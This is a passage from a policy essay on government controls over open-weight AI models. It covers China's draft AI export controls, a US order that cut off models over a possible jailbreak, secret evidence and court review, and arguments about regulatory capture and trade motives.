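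In October China proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, including some involving models, agents and computing clusters. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (October 2026) reports that the draft exempts technology already made public through open-source releases or papers. New open-source exports would go through a simplified licensing process. The commerce ministry said most AI technology would stay freely exportable and that preventing misuse was one of its aims. Until the final list takes effect, exporters of the listed technologies must register in advance, according to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (October 2026).

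The exemption is practical because K3 is already on computers all over the world. The licensing process matters more because, if it applies to new weights, a Chinese ministry could decide which models a hospital in Kenya or a start-up in Texas can download, without either having a say. The ministry might refuse a model because it helps with biological weapons, or because China would rather sell the technology than give it away.

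The Chinese draft also does not cover access to models through websites, apps and programming interfaces, which the American order of June covered. A company could keep selling access to a restricted model from its own servers, where it can still close accounts, but would need permission to send the model abroad.

### Secret evidence

Governments have two advantages over developers in setting limits on open-weight models. Intelligence agencies may know that a particular group is trying to use AI to attack a power grid, which Moonshot or Meta would have no way of finding out. A government can also impose limits on every company under its jurisdiction.

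The published evidence for using these powers against open-weight models is moderate. K3 completed one attack in ten attempts, which suggests a real danger to small organisations with poor security, but the testers found closed models far more capable. Officials may have stronger evidence in secret, in which case the public has to take their word for it. That is uncomfortable after the June order, which cut off two widely used models over a "possible" jailbreak and left outsiders with little evidence for judging whether the response was proportionate. *Anthropic and the Export Control Dilemma*, from the Washington research institute CSIS, describes how officials can do damage by controlling too much as well as too little.

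Courts could check some of this. Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, finds it unclear whether weights count as speech under the US Constitution, but argues that any licensing system for them should have First Amendment protections anyway. The Supreme Court required such protections for film licensing in 1965, when it ruled that a state censor had to decide quickly, go to court promptly if it wanted to ban a film, and prove its case there. A similar rule for weights would stop an agency from blocking a release by never answering. Judges can also read classified evidence in private, although the developer would find it hard to reply to evidence it hadn't seen.

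### Competition and trade

Critics of government control make three arguments, and the evidence for them is of uneven quality.

David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, has warned that safety rules could amount to regulatory capture, with large companies using them to keep competitors out. Axios agrees that closed developers stand to benefit from more scrutiny of open models. The law firm Mishcon de Reya takes Anthropic's concerns about cybersecurity seriously but thinks that restricting access may favour large AI companies. These views are evidence about motives, and they don't show that the rules would be bad. Anthropic's proposal to exempt less capable models would protect most small developers, and chip controls would hurt Nvidia, a large company. But Anthropic would gain if K3 disappeared, so it shouldn't choose the test or the pass mark.

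The argument that foreign releases escape these controls has much better support. GLM-5.2 came out the day after the June order, and K3 came out on schedule after two governments had tested it. Truth on the Market's *Open Models, Closed Minds* (2026) concludes that policymakers should drop export controls that don't achieve their aims, and that the companies providing access to models are often in the best position to act. Hosts would then do most of the work of limiting harmful uses, which they have done unevenly so far.

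There is also good evidence that officials act for reasons of trade and politics. Within a year, Kratsios went from opposing controls on open-weight models to accusing Moonshot of copying, and what changed in between was the arrival of a Chinese model that competed with American ones. Copying may well be a legitimate grievance, but an agency that can block dangerous models will come under pressure to use that power against cheap ones. Published test criteria would make it harder to hide a decision made for commercial reasons.

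Political pressure can also weaken a review. Nvidia and its allies had been campaigning against a ban, and MacCarthy believes this is partly why open-weight models also appear to be exempt from testing under the voluntary programme. If the exemption still applied in October, Meta could publish the weights of Muse Spark Open without a government test.
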